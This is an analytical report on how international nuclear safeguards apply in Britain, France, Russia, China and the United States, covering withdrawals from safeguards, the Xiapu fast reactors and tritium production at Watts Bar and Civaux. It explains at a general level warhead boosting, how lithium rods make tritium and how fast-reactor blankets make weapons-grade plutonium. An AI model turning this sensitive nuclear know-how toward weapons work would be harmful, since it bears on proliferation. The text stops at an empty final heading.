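Separating civil from military work was hardest at Britain's first two nuclear power stations. Calder Hall, on the Sellafield site, opened in 1956, and Chapelcross, in southern Scotland, followed in 1958. Each had four reactors that supplied the national grid and made plutonium for weapons. The UK government's *Plutonium and Aldermaston*, a history of the defence stockpile, explains how one reactor could do both. Fuel that spends a short time in a reactor yields mostly plutonium-239, the form weapon designers prefer. Leaving the fuel in for longer makes electricity more cheaply but adds other forms of plutonium. The operators changed how long they left the fuel in as defence needs changed.

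When safeguards began in the 1970s, the government kept both stations outside them and fuelled them with uranium that was also excluded, so it did not have to withdraw fuel from safeguards each time a reactor returned to military production. The government also kept the stations' output secret. A minister refused to give production figures for Chapelcross because its reactors were available for defence (Hansard, 1985).

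Some of the plutonium from these stations left the military side. In February 1984 the government put 545 kg of it under safeguards, and by June 1986 more than 1.5 tonnes from the two stations was under international safeguards, including some 700 kg that had gone abroad, according to Hansard (1986).

Their used fuel went to the same reprocessing plant at Sellafield as fuel from civil power stations. At first the plant processed the two kinds in separate runs so that weapons-grade plutonium would not mix with the rest. The same government history also describes civil work at Aldermaston, the weapons establishment, where staff developed fuel for civil research reactors. From 1973 Euratom could not apply safeguards to civil plutonium there, because the government wanted to protect secrets elsewhere on the site.

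The separation became cleaner after April 1995, when Britain announced that it had stopped producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for explosives. The Calder Hall reactors and their fuel came under safeguards in 1996 (Hansard, 2000). Chapelcross stayed out because it was making tritium for warheads. The Ministry of Defence's *The United Kingdom's Defence Nuclear Weapons Programme* confirms that, from 1998, used fuel from Chapelcross came under safeguards on arrival at Sellafield. Inspectors could therefore check the plutonium recovered from that fuel, even though the reactor was closed to them.

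### Withdrawals before 1998

During the first 20 years of the agreement, ministers told the IAEA and Euratom about withdrawals but told Parliament little. In July 1985 the energy minister, Alastair Goodlad, confirmed that Britain had withdrawn plutonium. He said that it had not come from civil reactors and that publishing the details would be against the public interest (Hansard, 1985).

In answer to further questions, Goodlad said that three permanent withdrawals were of plutonium from Calder Hall or Chapelcross (Hansard, 1986) and that they were for "defence purposes" (Hansard, *Nuclear Reactors*). His answers are consistent only if these two stations, which had supplied the grid since the 1950s, were not civil reactors. Hansard also records his figure of 50 temporary withdrawals of up to 12 grams of plutonium each, some of it from the electricity generating boards' reactors.

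Ministers then became less forthcoming again. Hansard (1989) records that some material had left safeguards temporarily for processing in plants that inspectors could not enter, but the minister would not discuss permanent withdrawals. In Hansard (1990), another minister refused to give even the annual number of withdrawals.

In 1994, Hansard's *Safeguards Agreement* recorded 571 British notifications since May 1979, or about 39 a year. Most concerned temporary processing at defence sites, depleted uranium for shielding, or small samples. The minister, Tim Eggar, said that 70 of the 571 involved plutonium, either as small samples or in exchanges that caused no "net transfer" out of safeguards (Hansard 1994).

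This does not obviously fit with the three permanent withdrawals for defence. The ministers' answers may be consistent if the military programme took out some plutonium and put in an equal weight of other plutonium, since there would then be no net transfer, but the answers do not establish that this happened. A net figure by weight also does not show changes in quality, and weapons-grade plutonium is more useful for bombs than plutonium from fuel used mainly to make electricity.

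By July 1998 the total was 591 (Hansard, 1998). Two years later the government placed a paper in the House of Commons Library that listed past notifications by year, material and quantity, with information on the reasons (Hansard, 2000). The paper gave MPs access to information that ministers had said in 1990 was too sensitive to publish.

### The 1998 promise and the yearly notices

The new policy came out of the Strategic Defence Review of July 1998. That September, Britain sent the IAEA a statement of the policy, which the agency circulated to all its members as INFCIRC/570, *Communication Received From the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (1998). The government kept its legal right to withdraw material, but said it would withdraw only small quantities "not suitable for nuclear explosive purposes", use none of them in nuclear weapons, and publish information on the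 withdrawals.

Britain could easily promise not to take plutonium from power stations at the time, because it already had more than it wanted. In the same statement, it reported 7.6 tonnes of plutonium outside safeguards and declared 4.4 tonnes of that surplus to defence needs. It also promised to carry out its planned reprocessing and enrichment under safeguards, but kept the right to resume unsafeguarded production until a treaty banned production for weapons.

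The defence secretary, George Robertson, ruled out publishing details before each withdrawal and said they would appear once a year (Hansard, 1998). ONR now publishes them, and its index page, *Withdrawal from safeguards*, has a notice for every year from 2015 to 2025.

ONR's latest report, *Withdrawals for 2025 (from 1 January 2025 to 31 December 2025)*, lists 26 notifications for a total of 408 kg of depleted uranium, the material left over from enrichment. Depleted uranium is very dense and absorbs radiation well, so manufacturers build it into containers for radioactive sources. Defence sites borrow these containers when they replace old sources, and the withdrawals are temporary. Three other notifications covered 5 grams of uranium and less than a milligram of plutonium and uranium, all for laboratory analysis, and Britain withdrew no enriched uranium.

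The table compares 2025 with the four years before it, using ONR's *Withdrawals for 2021*, *Withdrawals for 2022*, *Withdrawals for 2023* and *Withdrawals for 2024*.

| Year | Notifications involving depleted uranium | Depleted uranium (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 34 | 555.8 |
| 2022 | 24 | 454.3 |
| 2023 | 29 | 472.5 |
| 2024 | 33 | 586 |
| 2025 | 26 | 408 |

Adding up the column would be misleading, because a container that is withdrawn and returned several times may be counted each time. The number of notifications is also a much poorer guide than the type and quantity of material. Britain sent 29 notifications in 2025, not far below the yearly average before 1994, when withdrawals included plutonium for defence.

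The most notable recent entry is a withdrawal of 43.85 grams of plutonium in 2022, for analysis or research. It would take more than 180 withdrawals of that size to make up one significant quantity. ONR's *Withdrawals for 2018 (from 1 January 2018 to 31 December 2018)* also records the withdrawal from safeguards of 1.6 grams of highly enriched uranium, for radiation detectors. Highly enriched uranium is a weapons material, so this withdrawal is within the 1998 promise only if "not suitable" refers to the amount and the use as well as the type of material. That seems a fair reading for 1.6 grams, but the promise sets no upper limit, and a future government could stretch that reading to cover larger amounts.

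The notices don't name the sites involved, although the government once did. Hansard (2000) lists the suppliers and recipients for 20 notifications between May 1997 and the end of 1999. The suppliers included the National Physical Laboratory and the medical isotope company Nycomed Amersham, and the recipients included Aldermaston and the Devonport naval base. ONR explains that defence sites use civil suppliers because no facility outside safeguards has these specialist materials in the right form and quantity.

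### How far publication makes up for the right to withdraw

The notices are good evidence that Britain no longer takes plutonium for weapons from its civil stocks. They give quantities and reasons, and the IAEA receives its own notice before each withdrawal. To publish a false notice, Britain would therefore have to give the IAEA the same false information or contradict what the agency already knew.

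But outsiders can't make that comparison. Article 5, like the American agreement, lets the IAEA publish only summaries, and only with the government's consent. Readers therefore have to trust ONR, a British public body. The accounts behind the notices are also less exact than entries in milligrams suggest. In one set of ONR figures, Sellafield had an apparent gain of 16.785 kg of plutonium, or about two significant quantities. A secret withdrawal of a few kilograms might be hard to distinguish from measurement error on that scale. Seals and cameras at the selected stores give better protection than the notices do.

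Publication can also stop. The Ministry of Defence had reported to Parliament each year since 2011 on its nuclear weapon upgrades, but it published no report for 2023 or 2024, according to British Pugwash's *The Compelling Case for Scrutiny of DNE* (2026). ONR's notices are a separate series from a different part of government and have continued without a break since at least 2015, but they too depend on the government's willingness to publish.

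When Britain negotiated a new safeguards agreement for Brexit, INFCIRC/951, it could have made the promise binding by limiting withdrawals to small quantities for non-explosive uses, without changing its practice. Instead, Article 14 allows any withdrawal for national security reasons, with no limit on quantity or use. A future government that wanted civil plutonium for warheads would have to abandon a policy that Britain announced to every IAEA member, and would probably face diplomatic consequences, but it would not have to break the agreement. It would send the IAEA a confidential notice, and the public might find out the following year.

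## France, Russia and China: facilities chosen by the state

The French, Russian and Chinese agreements cover only the sites each government chooses to offer, and a government can leave out a power station or a fuel plant without a security reason. The American and British agreements cover the whole civilian nuclear industry except for sites the government removes for national security reasons.

In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards at six facilities in France, Russia and China combined, according to the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2026*. Only one of the six was a power reactor, although the three countries have well over a hundred. Japan, which must open all its civilian nuclear material to inspection, had 126 facilities under safeguards in 2023, according to the IAEA.

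The table shows how coverage has changed. The 1986 details come from von Baeckmann, and the 2019 details come from Hiroshima for Global Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to NWS and Non-Parties to the NPT*.

| State | 1986 | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | A used fuel pond at a reprocessing plant | A reprocessing plant, an enrichment plant and a fuel factory | The same three types |
| Russia (Soviet Union in 1986) | A power reactor and a research reactor | A store | A store |
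| China | No agreement yet | A power reactor, a research reactor and an enrichment plant | A power reactor and an enrichment plant |

None of the three governments had made a broad pledge like Johnson's in 1967. France and China had not yet joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty when they signed their agreements. China joined in March 1992, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. France was the last of the five to join, in August that year, according to the French nuclear safety institute IRSN. Adams (2017), in *Comparison of the Obligations Contained in Voluntary Offer Safeguards Agreements*, remarks that few people know how the five states' obligations differ. The differences matter because a "voluntary offer" can cover nearly all of a country's civilian plants or only a single warehouse.

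### France: Euratom everywhere, the IAEA at three plants

France concluded its agreement with Euratom and the IAEA in July 1978 (IAEA, *Texte de l'Accord conclu le 27 juillet 1978 entre la France*, 1981). Under Article 1, France accepts safeguards on nuclear material that it has designated, in facilities or parts of facilities on a list that it draws up. It can remove an entry from the list at any time and must inform Euratom and the IAEA, but the article does not require it to give a reason. Article 14 lets France withdraw material on much the same terms as Britain.

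The preamble to France's agreement describes its aim as "necessarily different" from that of agreements with states that have no nuclear weapons. France wanted to encourage more countries to accept safeguards. Unlike the British and American preambles, the French one does not mention sparing other countries a commercial disadvantage. The agreement also does not oblige France to open the plants that compete with those countries' plants.

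Euratom's coverage of France is much wider than the IAEA's. Operators of civilian sites must declare the technical characteristics of their plants to Euratom, keep and submit accounts of their nuclear material, and admit Euratom's inspectors. Euratom can sanction operators who break the rules. These duties apply to all civilian nuclear material in France, across nearly 180 material balance areas, according to *Euratom and IAEA Safeguards in France*. A French power station is therefore under a form of international safeguards even if the government has never offered it to the IAEA.

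Under Article 3 of the agreement, the IAEA verifies Euratom's results and makes some measurements and observations of its own to do so. It must take account of how effective Euratom's system is, and the two bodies must avoid duplicating each other's work. The IAEA's role resembles that of an outside auditor who tests the work of a company's existing auditors and recounts part of the stock.

In 2024 France had 17 facilities liable to IAEA inspection, containing 38 material balance areas, about a fifth of Euratom's total. The IAEA selected three of them: the reprocessing plant at La Hague, on the Normandy coast, and two plants in the south, the Georges Besse enrichment plant and a factory at Marcoule that mixes plutonium with uranium to make reactor fuel. The Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace reports that IAEA inspectors made 10 visits to these plants that year and spent 61 person-days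 there. It took the figures from a French government committee, because the IAEA does not publish the number of its inspections in nuclear-weapon states.

These are sensible plants to choose, since they either handle separated plutonium or have machines that could make highly enriched uranium. But 61 person-days is very little for three such plants. The American agreement would allow 50 inspector-days a year at one ordinary power reactor. With so little time on site, the IAEA must rely heavily on Euratom's inspectors, who are employed by the European Commission. *Inspections*, part of the French engineering reference work Techniques de l'Ingénieur, describes the Commission's inspections as far more numerous than the IAEA's.

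Euratom's inspections do not fully explain why the IAEA does little in France, because Euratom also inspects in Germany and the Netherlands. In 2023 the IAEA had 65 German facilities under safeguards, although Germany had closed its last power reactors that April. The Netherlands, with a small nuclear industry, had nine. Euratom's presence saves the IAEA some work in all three countries, but only France could decide how much of its industry to put on the list.

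Euratom's coverage is also weak where civilian and military work meet. One of its regulations, reproduced by the legal database Lexaris, calls for special safeguards procedures for French installations and materials that may be involved in "the production cycle for defence needs". Britain had the same difficulty at Calder Hall. The problem may grow in France, which plans to make tritium for its warheads in the Civaux power reactors. Euratom's mandate is to check that civilian material is used only as intended, not to keep France from making weapons.

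Like the United States, France can reject individual IAEA inspectors and keep sensitive design documents on its own premises. Euratom can reject inspectors too. France's additional protocol allows some "complementary access", meaning IAEA visits beyond routine inspections, but its provisions are narrower than those in the American protocol. The Russian and Chinese protocols have no such provisions.

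### Russia: from working reactors to one store

The list the Soviet Union offered in 1985 included several nuclear power stations and research reactors, but not the plants that enriched uranium and separated plutonium, which matter most for making bombs.

Von Baeckmann quotes three purposes from the preamble, which are to bring more countries into the Non-Proliferation Treaty, to develop safeguards further, and to encourage more states to accept them. He notes that the Soviet agreement especially emphasizes improving inspection techniques. A few modern reactors were enough for this work. In 1986 the IAEA inspected one research reactor and one power reactor, which he describes as "most modern", and used part of the inspection effort to train inspectors and develop methods.

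The Soviet offer also had some diplomatic effect. At the UN General Assembly in late 1985, Indonesia's delegate welcomed the offer and a Chinese announcement from that September as signs that both countries had confidence in the IAEA's safeguards. Indonesia already had a comprehensive safeguards agreement. To a government in that position, it probably mattered that the Soviet Union had accepted inspectors at all, regardless of how many reactors they could visit.

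By 2019 the IAEA no longer applied safeguards at any Russian reactor. Its list of facilities for 2023 has only one Russian entry, a storage facility at Angarsk in Siberia, and its count for 2024 also includes just one Russian storage facility. Russia has the largest uranium enrichment industry in the world, but none of its enrichment plants is on the 2023 list.

The Angarsk store belongs to the International Uranium Enrichment Centre, which Russia founded in 2007 to supply enriched uranium to countries without enrichment plants. In 2010 Russia agreed with the IAEA to keep a reserve of 120 tonnes of low-enriched uranium there. If a country loses its normal supply for political reasons, it can ask the IAEA for fuel from the reserve. Inspection makes the reserve more credible by showing possible buyers that the uranium exists and is still there, but it provides almost no information about the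 rest of Russia's civilian industry.

It is harder to say why the reactors dropped out. Russia may have taken them off its list, or the IAEA may have stopped selecting them, and the public counts would look the same either way. Money is a plausible reason. Hibbs recalls that under Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the IAEA until 2009, the agency would add safeguards in a nuclear-weapon state only for a specific benefit or if a member state paid. Routine visits to an ordinary power reactor in Russia would have had trouble meeting that test once the IAEA had learned what it could from them. (Russia's talks with the United States about inspecting surplus weapons material took place outside this agreement.)

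### China: an experimental reactor and an imported enrichment plant

China was the last of the five nuclear-weapon states to make an offer. At the IAEA's general conference in September 1985, its delegate Zhou Ping said China would place "some of its civilian nuclear installations" under safeguards "at an appropriate time". The Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection* reports that the news surprised other delegates, and that Zhou did not say which installations he meant. The IAEA had just made its first inspection in the Soviet Union, which left China the only one of the five where it had made none.

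China and the IAEA negotiated their safeguards agreement for three years and signed it on 20 September 1988. It came into force a year later (IAEA, *Accord du 20 septembre 1988 entre la République populaire de Chine*, 1989). The agreement follows the framework common to all five nuclear-weapon states' agreements, and China decides which facilities to offer for inspection. China's additional protocol has applied since March 2002, but it only requires China to supply information.

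The IAEA's 2023 list includes two Chinese facilities. One is the HTR-PM, an advanced reactor at Rongcheng in Shandong province. In an ordinary power reactor, the fuel comes in large assemblies with serial numbers, which inspectors can count. The HTR-PM uses hundreds of thousands of fuel balls, each slightly smaller than a tennis ball, which move through the reactor while it runs. Inspectors need different methods to account for them, and will need the same methods if a country without nuclear weapons builds such a reactor. This would be a good reason for the IAEA to select the HTR-PM over one of China's many conventional reactors, and the choice fits the agency's old preference for advanced plants.

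The other facility is a centrifuge enrichment plant in Shaanxi province, in central China. Russia supplied the plant and required that it be inspected.

Some indirect evidence also suggests that China has used its right of withdrawal. Hiroshima for Global Peace quotes the IAEA's conclusion for 2019, which reports no withdrawals from the selected facilities in France, Russia, Britain and the United States. Only China is left out, presumably because it withdrew something that year, as its agreement allows. The quantity may have been trivial, like the grams that Britain withdraws for laboratory work. But Britain publishes the type and amount, and the IAEA's conclusion gives neither for China. A Chinese research reactor that was under safeguards in 2019 was off the list by 2023, though this may be unrelated to the withdrawal.

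### Inspection as a condition of sale

The treaty allows its members to supply nuclear material, or equipment specially made to produce it, to a state without nuclear weapons only if the material will be under safeguards. It has no such rule for sales to a nuclear-weapon state, so a foreign company or government that wants the IAEA to inspect its material in France or China has to negotiate for inspections.

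Hibbs reported in 2013 that the IAEA applied safeguards at one of two Russian-supplied enrichment plants in China because Russia had called for them in its supply agreement. The contract alone could not bring inspectors to the plant, because it did not bind the IAEA. China also had to put the plant on its list of facilities offered for inspection, and the IAEA had to select it. But the contract gave China a reason to offer a type of plant that Russia does not open to IAEA inspectors at home.

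Customers can impose the same condition as suppliers. Hibbs adds that the IAEA inspects some plutonium in France and Britain because reprocessing contracts require it. Suppose a Japanese power company sends used fuel to La Hague. The fuel was under IAEA safeguards in Japan, but Euratom takes charge of it in France, and the treaty does not require the IAEA to keep following it. If the contract requires it, the plutonium can remain under IAEA safeguards in France. The customer can then show its own public, and the country that sold it the uranium, that its plutonium has not ended up in a French warhead.

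Article 23 of the French agreement gives such conditions legal force. It suspends inspections under France's existing safeguards agreements with the IAEA while the voluntary offer is in force. In return, the material under safeguards must at all times be "at least equivalent in quantity and composition" to what those agreements would have covered. If France later reports another supply deal that requires safeguards, the three parties consult about extending the arrangement to it.

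This clause limits France's power to remove sites from its list, which looks unlimited in Article 1. If the other agreements would have put five tonnes of plutonium under inspection, France may still remove any site, but it must leave enough on the list for the IAEA to have five tonnes of similar plutonium under safeguards. According to von Baeckmann, all four agreements in force when he wrote, including the Soviet one, had a similar clause.

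France can substitute other plutonium of the same quality for the five tonnes under inspection, so a foreign customer cannot be sure that inspectors are watching the plutonium from its own fuel. A rule like this is hard to avoid at a reprocessing plant, because the plant dissolves fuel from several sources and its operators cannot tell afterwards which fuel the plutonium came from. Article 23 also covers mixtures. If a plant processes 30 kg of safeguarded plutonium together with 70 kg of other plutonium, safeguards apply to all 100 kg while they are mixed. After separation, the parties divide any loss or gain in the same proportions, so a loss of 1 kg would reduce the safeguarded share by 0.3 kg.

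Von Baeckmann writes that "a major fraction" of the IAEA's inspection effort in nuclear-weapon states in 1986 went to facilities selected to meet obligations of this kind. That finding is 40 years old, and he does not break it down by country. It still suggests that inspectors went mainly to facilities where another party had already secured a promise of inspection, and secondarily to plants that were technically interesting or commercially sensitive.

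At the end of 2023, facilities under the five voluntary offers held 10,892 significant quantities of separated plutonium, according to the IAEA. That is about 87 tonnes, or 90 per cent of all separated plutonium under IAEA safeguards. Nearly all of it must have been in France, Britain and the United States, because the Chinese and Russian sites on the list are not plutonium plants. Reprocessing for foreign customers helps explain why France's short list of inspected sites includes its main plutonium plants. Such contracts do not explain the whole amount, since the American store at Savannah River holds government plutonium.

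Diplomatic appeals have achieved less than contracts. A government loses little by ignoring a resolution, but it may have to do without a plant if it refuses the supplier's terms. In 2010 the treaty's members called by consensus for wider safeguards in nuclear-weapon states, though only "in the most economic and practical way possible". According to Hibbs, one member of the IAEA's board urged all five states at a June 2013 meeting to offer more facilities, particularly enrichment and reprocessing plants. Between 2019 and 2024 the number of facilities under safeguards in France, Russia and China fell from seven to six.

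The commercial route covers only the plants and material in the contract, and it lasts only as long as the foreign interest does. France would have to keep less material under inspection if foreign customers took their plutonium home and sent no more fuel. A supplier may also choose not to require inspection. Under Russia's terms, the IAEA inspected only one of the two enrichment plants that Russia supplied to China.

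### China's newer enrichment plants and the Xiapu reactors

Since it bought the Russian plants, China has built more enrichment plants with centrifuges of its own design, and no foreign supplier could set terms for those. The IAEA's list for 2023 includes only one Chinese enrichment plant, the one in Shaanxi, and the count for 2024 is still one.

Outsiders cannot tell whether China has offered the newer plants for inspection. The IAEA's list shows only the facilities it has selected, and China, unlike the United States, does not publish its list of eligible ones. China may have left the newer plants off its list, or it may have offered them and the IAEA did not want to pay for inspecting them.

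The same uncertainty applies to two fast reactors at Xiapu, on the coast of Fujian province, where it causes more concern. China began building the first in 2017 and the second in 2020, and presents both as civilian power projects. Neither is on the IAEA's list for 2023. The count for 2024 includes one Chinese power reactor, the same number as in 2023, so the IAEA has evidently not added them.

Analysts worry about these reactors because of the plutonium they can make. Most power reactors slow the neutrons released when atoms split, but fast reactors do not. Operators can surround a fast reactor's core with a "blanket" of uranium, which absorbs stray neutrons and gradually turns into plutonium. This plutonium is mostly plutonium-239, the form best suited to bombs, and it can be weapons-grade even if the reactor has supplied the grid throughout. China would still need to reprocess the blanket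 to extract the plutonium, and it is building reprocessing plants for its civilian programme.

China shut its old plutonium production reactors decades ago, so its stock of military plutonium is limited. It is now expanding its arsenal, which the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace calls a "rapid nuclear buildup". China also stopped sending the IAEA yearly figures for its civilian plutonium after reporting the amount it held at the end of 2016. To an outside analyst, a growing arsenal, a new source of suitable plutonium and less published information together look like preparation for making more warheads.

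This evidence does not prove that China intends to use the Xiapu plutonium in weapons. Chinese planners have wanted fast reactors for energy since long before the present build-up, because such reactors can extract much more energy from the same uranium, and France, Japan and Russia built them for the same purpose. China could also build a dedicated military reactor if it wanted one, without the expense of a power station. Suspicion of Xiapu rests mainly on what the reactors could do and on China's silence about them.

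Foreign supply brought inspectors to the plant in Shaanxi but not to Xiapu. Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, delivered fuel for the first Xiapu reactor in 2022, and Russia could have asked for IAEA safeguards in return. Whatever assurances of peaceful use Russia obtained, the reactor was not on the IAEA's list the following year.

Even if the IAEA selected both reactors, inspection would not establish China's intentions. China could still withdraw the plutonium for weapons after giving confidential notice. Inspectors could measure how much blanket material left the reactors and track where it went next, if the reprocessing plant was also under safeguards. Other governments would learn much less, perhaps only that the IAEA's yearly conclusion had again omitted China from the states with no withdrawals. That conclusion would not show whether China had withdrawn a laboratory sample or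 enough plutonium for a hundred bombs.

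## Commercial power reactors that make tritium for weapons

China has not said that the Xiapu reactors will serve its weapons programme, but the United States and France have been open about using power stations for theirs. The Watts Bar nuclear plant in Tennessee has made tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, for American warheads for more than 20 years. In March 2024 the French government announced that the Civaux power station, south of Poitiers, would also make tritium for weapons.

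Both plants sell electricity to the public. Neither country breaks its safeguards agreement by making tritium in them. IAEA inspectors would not measure the tritium even if they visited, because safeguards cover only uranium, plutonium and thorium.

### What tritium does in a warhead

A modern warhead contains a few grams of tritium mixed with deuterium, both of which are forms of hydrogen. Just before the explosion, this gas flows into a hollow core of plutonium. The plutonium atoms begin to split, and the heat makes the hydrogen atoms fuse, which releases a burst of fast neutrons. These neutrons split far more of the plutonium before the core blows apart. This process, called "boosting", lets designers make a powerful warhead that is small and needs little plutonium.

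Tritium has a half-life of 12.3 years, so a stock shrinks quickly:

fraction left after t years = (1/2)^(t/12.3)

A 10 kg stock of tritium loses about 550 g in its first year, and only about a quarter is left after 25 years. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, which is why Britain could stop making plutonium for weapons in 1995 and still keep its warheads. A country that stops making tritium must rely on its reserves and the tritium from retired warheads.

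To make tritium, engineers expose lithium-6 to neutrons:

lithium-6 + neutron → helium-4 + tritium

A power reactor produces many neutrons. Its fuel assemblies are bundles of thin tubes filled with uranium pellets, along with some empty guide tubes for control rods. Many assemblies have no control rods, so operators can put lithium rods in their guide tubes and leave them there until the reactor next stops for refuelling.

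### Watts Bar: weapons work for a fee per rod

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a utility owned by the federal government, runs Watts Bar. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Amended Record of Decision for the Production of Tritium* (2023), the department announced in May 1999 that it would pay TVA to irradiate lithium rods in Watts Bar 1 and in two reactors at another TVA plant, Sequoyah, and the NRC amended the reactors' licences in 2002. The department dates production at Watts Bar 1 from 2003, though TVA gives 2004. TVA began loading rods into the second Watts Bar reactor in 2020, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2024).

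TVA works under an agreement with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the country's warheads. According to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2020), a government laboratory designs the rods, WesDyne makes them in South Carolina, and TVA irradiates them for a fee per rod. Another contractor then extracts the tritium at Savannah River, a government site where the IAEA also inspects a plutonium store.

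The lithium rods absorb neutrons that would otherwise help keep the reactor running. According to slides by Senor, a core with these rods therefore needs fuel with higher enrichment, and more fresh assemblies in each cycle, to meet the plant's energy goals. The NNSA pays for the extra uranium.

According to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), each rod produces about 10,000 curies of tritium, which is roughly one gram. In 2020 the NNSA wanted to raise Watts Bar's output to about 2,800 grams by September 2025, which would take about 2,700 rods at that rate. The old limit was 1,792 rods in each reactor. TVA's *Amended Record of Decision for the Production of Tritium* (2024) announced that it would increase the number of rods, and the NRC has amended the plant's licence to allow more. The NNSA has since reported record extractions of tritium in the 2025 and 2026 fiscal years.

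Watts Bar remains an ordinary power station in most respects. It supplies about 2,300 megawatts to the regional grid, according to the Tennessee Valley Authority's *Watts Bar Nuclear Units 1 and 2 License Renewal* (2026). Its licences run until 2036 and 2055, and TVA is considering applying for another 20 years on each.

### Civaux: announced in 2024, present state unclear

Sébastien Lecornu, then France's armed forces minister, announced the Civaux plan on 18 March 2024. The Ministère des Armées said that both reactors would irradiate lithium while producing as much electricity as before, and that officials had studied the idea since the 1990s. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *France to produce tritium for nuclear weapons in EDF civilian nuclear reactors* (2024), France had until then made its tritium in reactors belonging to the CEA, its atomic energy commission.

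The state-owned utility EDF runs Civaux. EDF's head of nuclear production, Etienne Dutheil, said the government wanted a second source of irradiated material (*Bloomberg's EDF to Produce Radioactive Material for France’s Nuclear Weapons*). France therefore had another way to make tritium besides using a power station.

EDF (2024) published a leaflet on the method two weeks after the announcement. The CEA will supply rods containing a lithium ceramic inside two layers of metal. Each reactor holds 205 fuel assemblies, of which 73 have control rods, so 132 could take lithium. EDF expects to use only a small part of the available space. After one fuel cycle, staff will remove and pack the rods and hand them to the CEA, which will extract the tritium at its own site. EDF, the CEA and the government were to sign an agreement on each party's rights and duties.

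EDF planned to apply to the nuclear safety regulator in September 2024 and to run a trial in 2025. It is unclear whether the trial took place. EDF's *Rapport annuel d’information du public relatif aux installations nucléaires de base* (2026) lists seven administrative procedures that Civaux began in 2025, and none concerns lithium or tritium. But an application filed in 2024, as planned, would not appear on that list.

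France may now need more tritium than it expected when it chose Civaux. The French president announced an increase in the number of warheads on 2 March 2026, according to *Lettre parlementaire* (2026), a letter to members of parliament from the campaign group ICAN France. Cartier (2026), in *Les cocottes de Valduc peuvent-elles fournir suffisamment de matières*, asks whether the country has enough weapons material for the larger arsenal.

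### Why inspectors do not count tritium

Under the IAEA's founding statute, safeguards cover only forms of uranium, plutonium and thorium. A country cannot make a nuclear bomb without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, even if it has tritium, so inspectors who account for those two materials can detect a weapons programme without measuring tritium. Tritium also has civilian uses, such as fusion research and exit signs that glow without electricity, and some power reactors produce it as an unwanted by-product. Exporting countries control its sale, but the IAEA does not account for it anywhere, even in states without nuclear weapons.

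The safeguards rules leave out tritium. This makes good sense in a country with no bombs, because tritium matters little to a state starting a weapons programme. It works less well in the United States or France, which already have the plutonium and the warheads and need tritium to keep the warheads working.

Both Watts Bar reactors and both Sequoyah reactors are on the 2018 list of American facilities eligible for inspection. The national security exclusion would seem to cover making an ingredient of warheads, but the NRC list gives no reason for including these reactors. The government may have considered only the uranium and plutonium at Watts Bar, neither of which goes into weapons. It may also have based its decision on secrecy, since it excluded the rod project's areas at the Westinghouse factory in South Carolina, where an inspector could perhaps learn something about the rods' design.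 A plant on the eligible list may therefore do military work as well as civilian work.

The IAEA has not selected Watts Bar for inspection. If it did, inspectors might well see workers lifting lithium rods out of the fuel. But the rods contain none of the material the IAEA accounts for, so the government would not have to notify it of a withdrawal when shipping them to Savannah River. The inspectors would correctly report that the uranium figures balanced, but a reader would be wrong to conclude from their report that Watts Bar did no military work.

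The same thing can happen at any inspected site that serves a military programme through an output the inspectors do not measure. For example, a power station under full safeguards may supply electricity to a warhead factory through the grid. Inspectors can establish what happened to the material they count, but they could not call the whole site civilian without knowing about everything else that leaves it.

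Other officials measure some of the tritium because it pollutes water. In a 1999 study of the programme, the Department of Energy estimated that each rod would leak about one curie a year into the reactor's cooling water, and TVA later compared this estimate with experience at Watts Bar. French power stations also publish figures for their radioactive discharges. However, every such reactor releases some tritium in normal operation, so a small trial at Civaux might not stand out in those figures.

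### Fuel that comes without foreign promises

Export conditions, which are separate from IAEA inspection, do restrict what Watts Bar can do. Countries that export uranium or enrichment technology often require the buyer to promise peaceful use. Suppose a foreign mine sells uranium to an American utility on that condition, and the utility burns it in a reactor full of lithium rods. None of the uranium would end up in a bomb, but its neutrons would make tritium for one. The IAEA's accounts would show nothing wrong, yet the seller could reasonably say that the buyer had broken the promise.

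Uranium that carries such a promise is called "obligated", and other uranium is "unobligated". Senor's slides confirm that Watts Bar's fuel must be unobligated. Exchange Monitor reports that TVA must burn US government uranium in any cycle that produces tritium, because the gas is for nuclear weapons.

Such fuel is hard to find because the country's only commercial enricher, Urenco USA, uses European centrifuges that were supplied on a promise of peaceful use. A mine in Wyoming could supply uranium with no foreign conditions attached, but enriching it at Urenco would make it subject to that promise.

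The NNSA has therefore turned to its own stock of highly enriched uranium, some of it left over from the Cold War. ExecutiveGov's *NNSA, Tennessee Valley Authority Partner to Down-Blend Highly Enriched Uranium* reports an agreement, made when Rick Perry was energy secretary, to dilute unobligated uranium from this stock into reactor fuel. The agreement was meant to provide a seven-year supply, with TVA arranging storage until 2040. TVA burns the diluted uranium alongside the lithium rods in Watts Bar 1, according to Defense Daily's *NNSA, TVA Forge New Interagency Agreement on Uranium for Tritium Production*.

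Diluting 1 kg of uranium at 93 per cent enrichment with natural uranium gives about 22 kg at 4.95 per cent, the current limit for Watts Bar's fuel. Governments usually present such dilution as disarmament, because it turns weapons material into fuel for power stations. At Watts Bar, the fuel also helps to maintain the remaining weapons, because the plant makes tritium for them.

This is only a guess, but the need for unobligated fuel may also explain why the American Centrifuge Plant in Ohio was missing from the 2018 eligible list. Its centrifuges are an American design, so it could in principle enrich uranium for military purposes without breaking a promise to a foreign supplier.

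France faces the same question, which EDF's leaflet does not mention. France no longer mines uranium, so Civaux depends on imports or existing stocks, and some imported uranium carries peaceful-use conditions. The International Panel on Fissile Materials noted the American fuel rule when it reported the French plan. France may have set aside unobligated fuel for Civaux, or it may interpret its suppliers' restrictions more narrowly.

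Unlike safeguards, these promises cover what the uranium is used for as well as where it is. They have made the American programme more expensive and complicated, but they have not stopped it, because a government with enough uranium of its own does not need the foreign supplier.

### Have the two governments erased the line?

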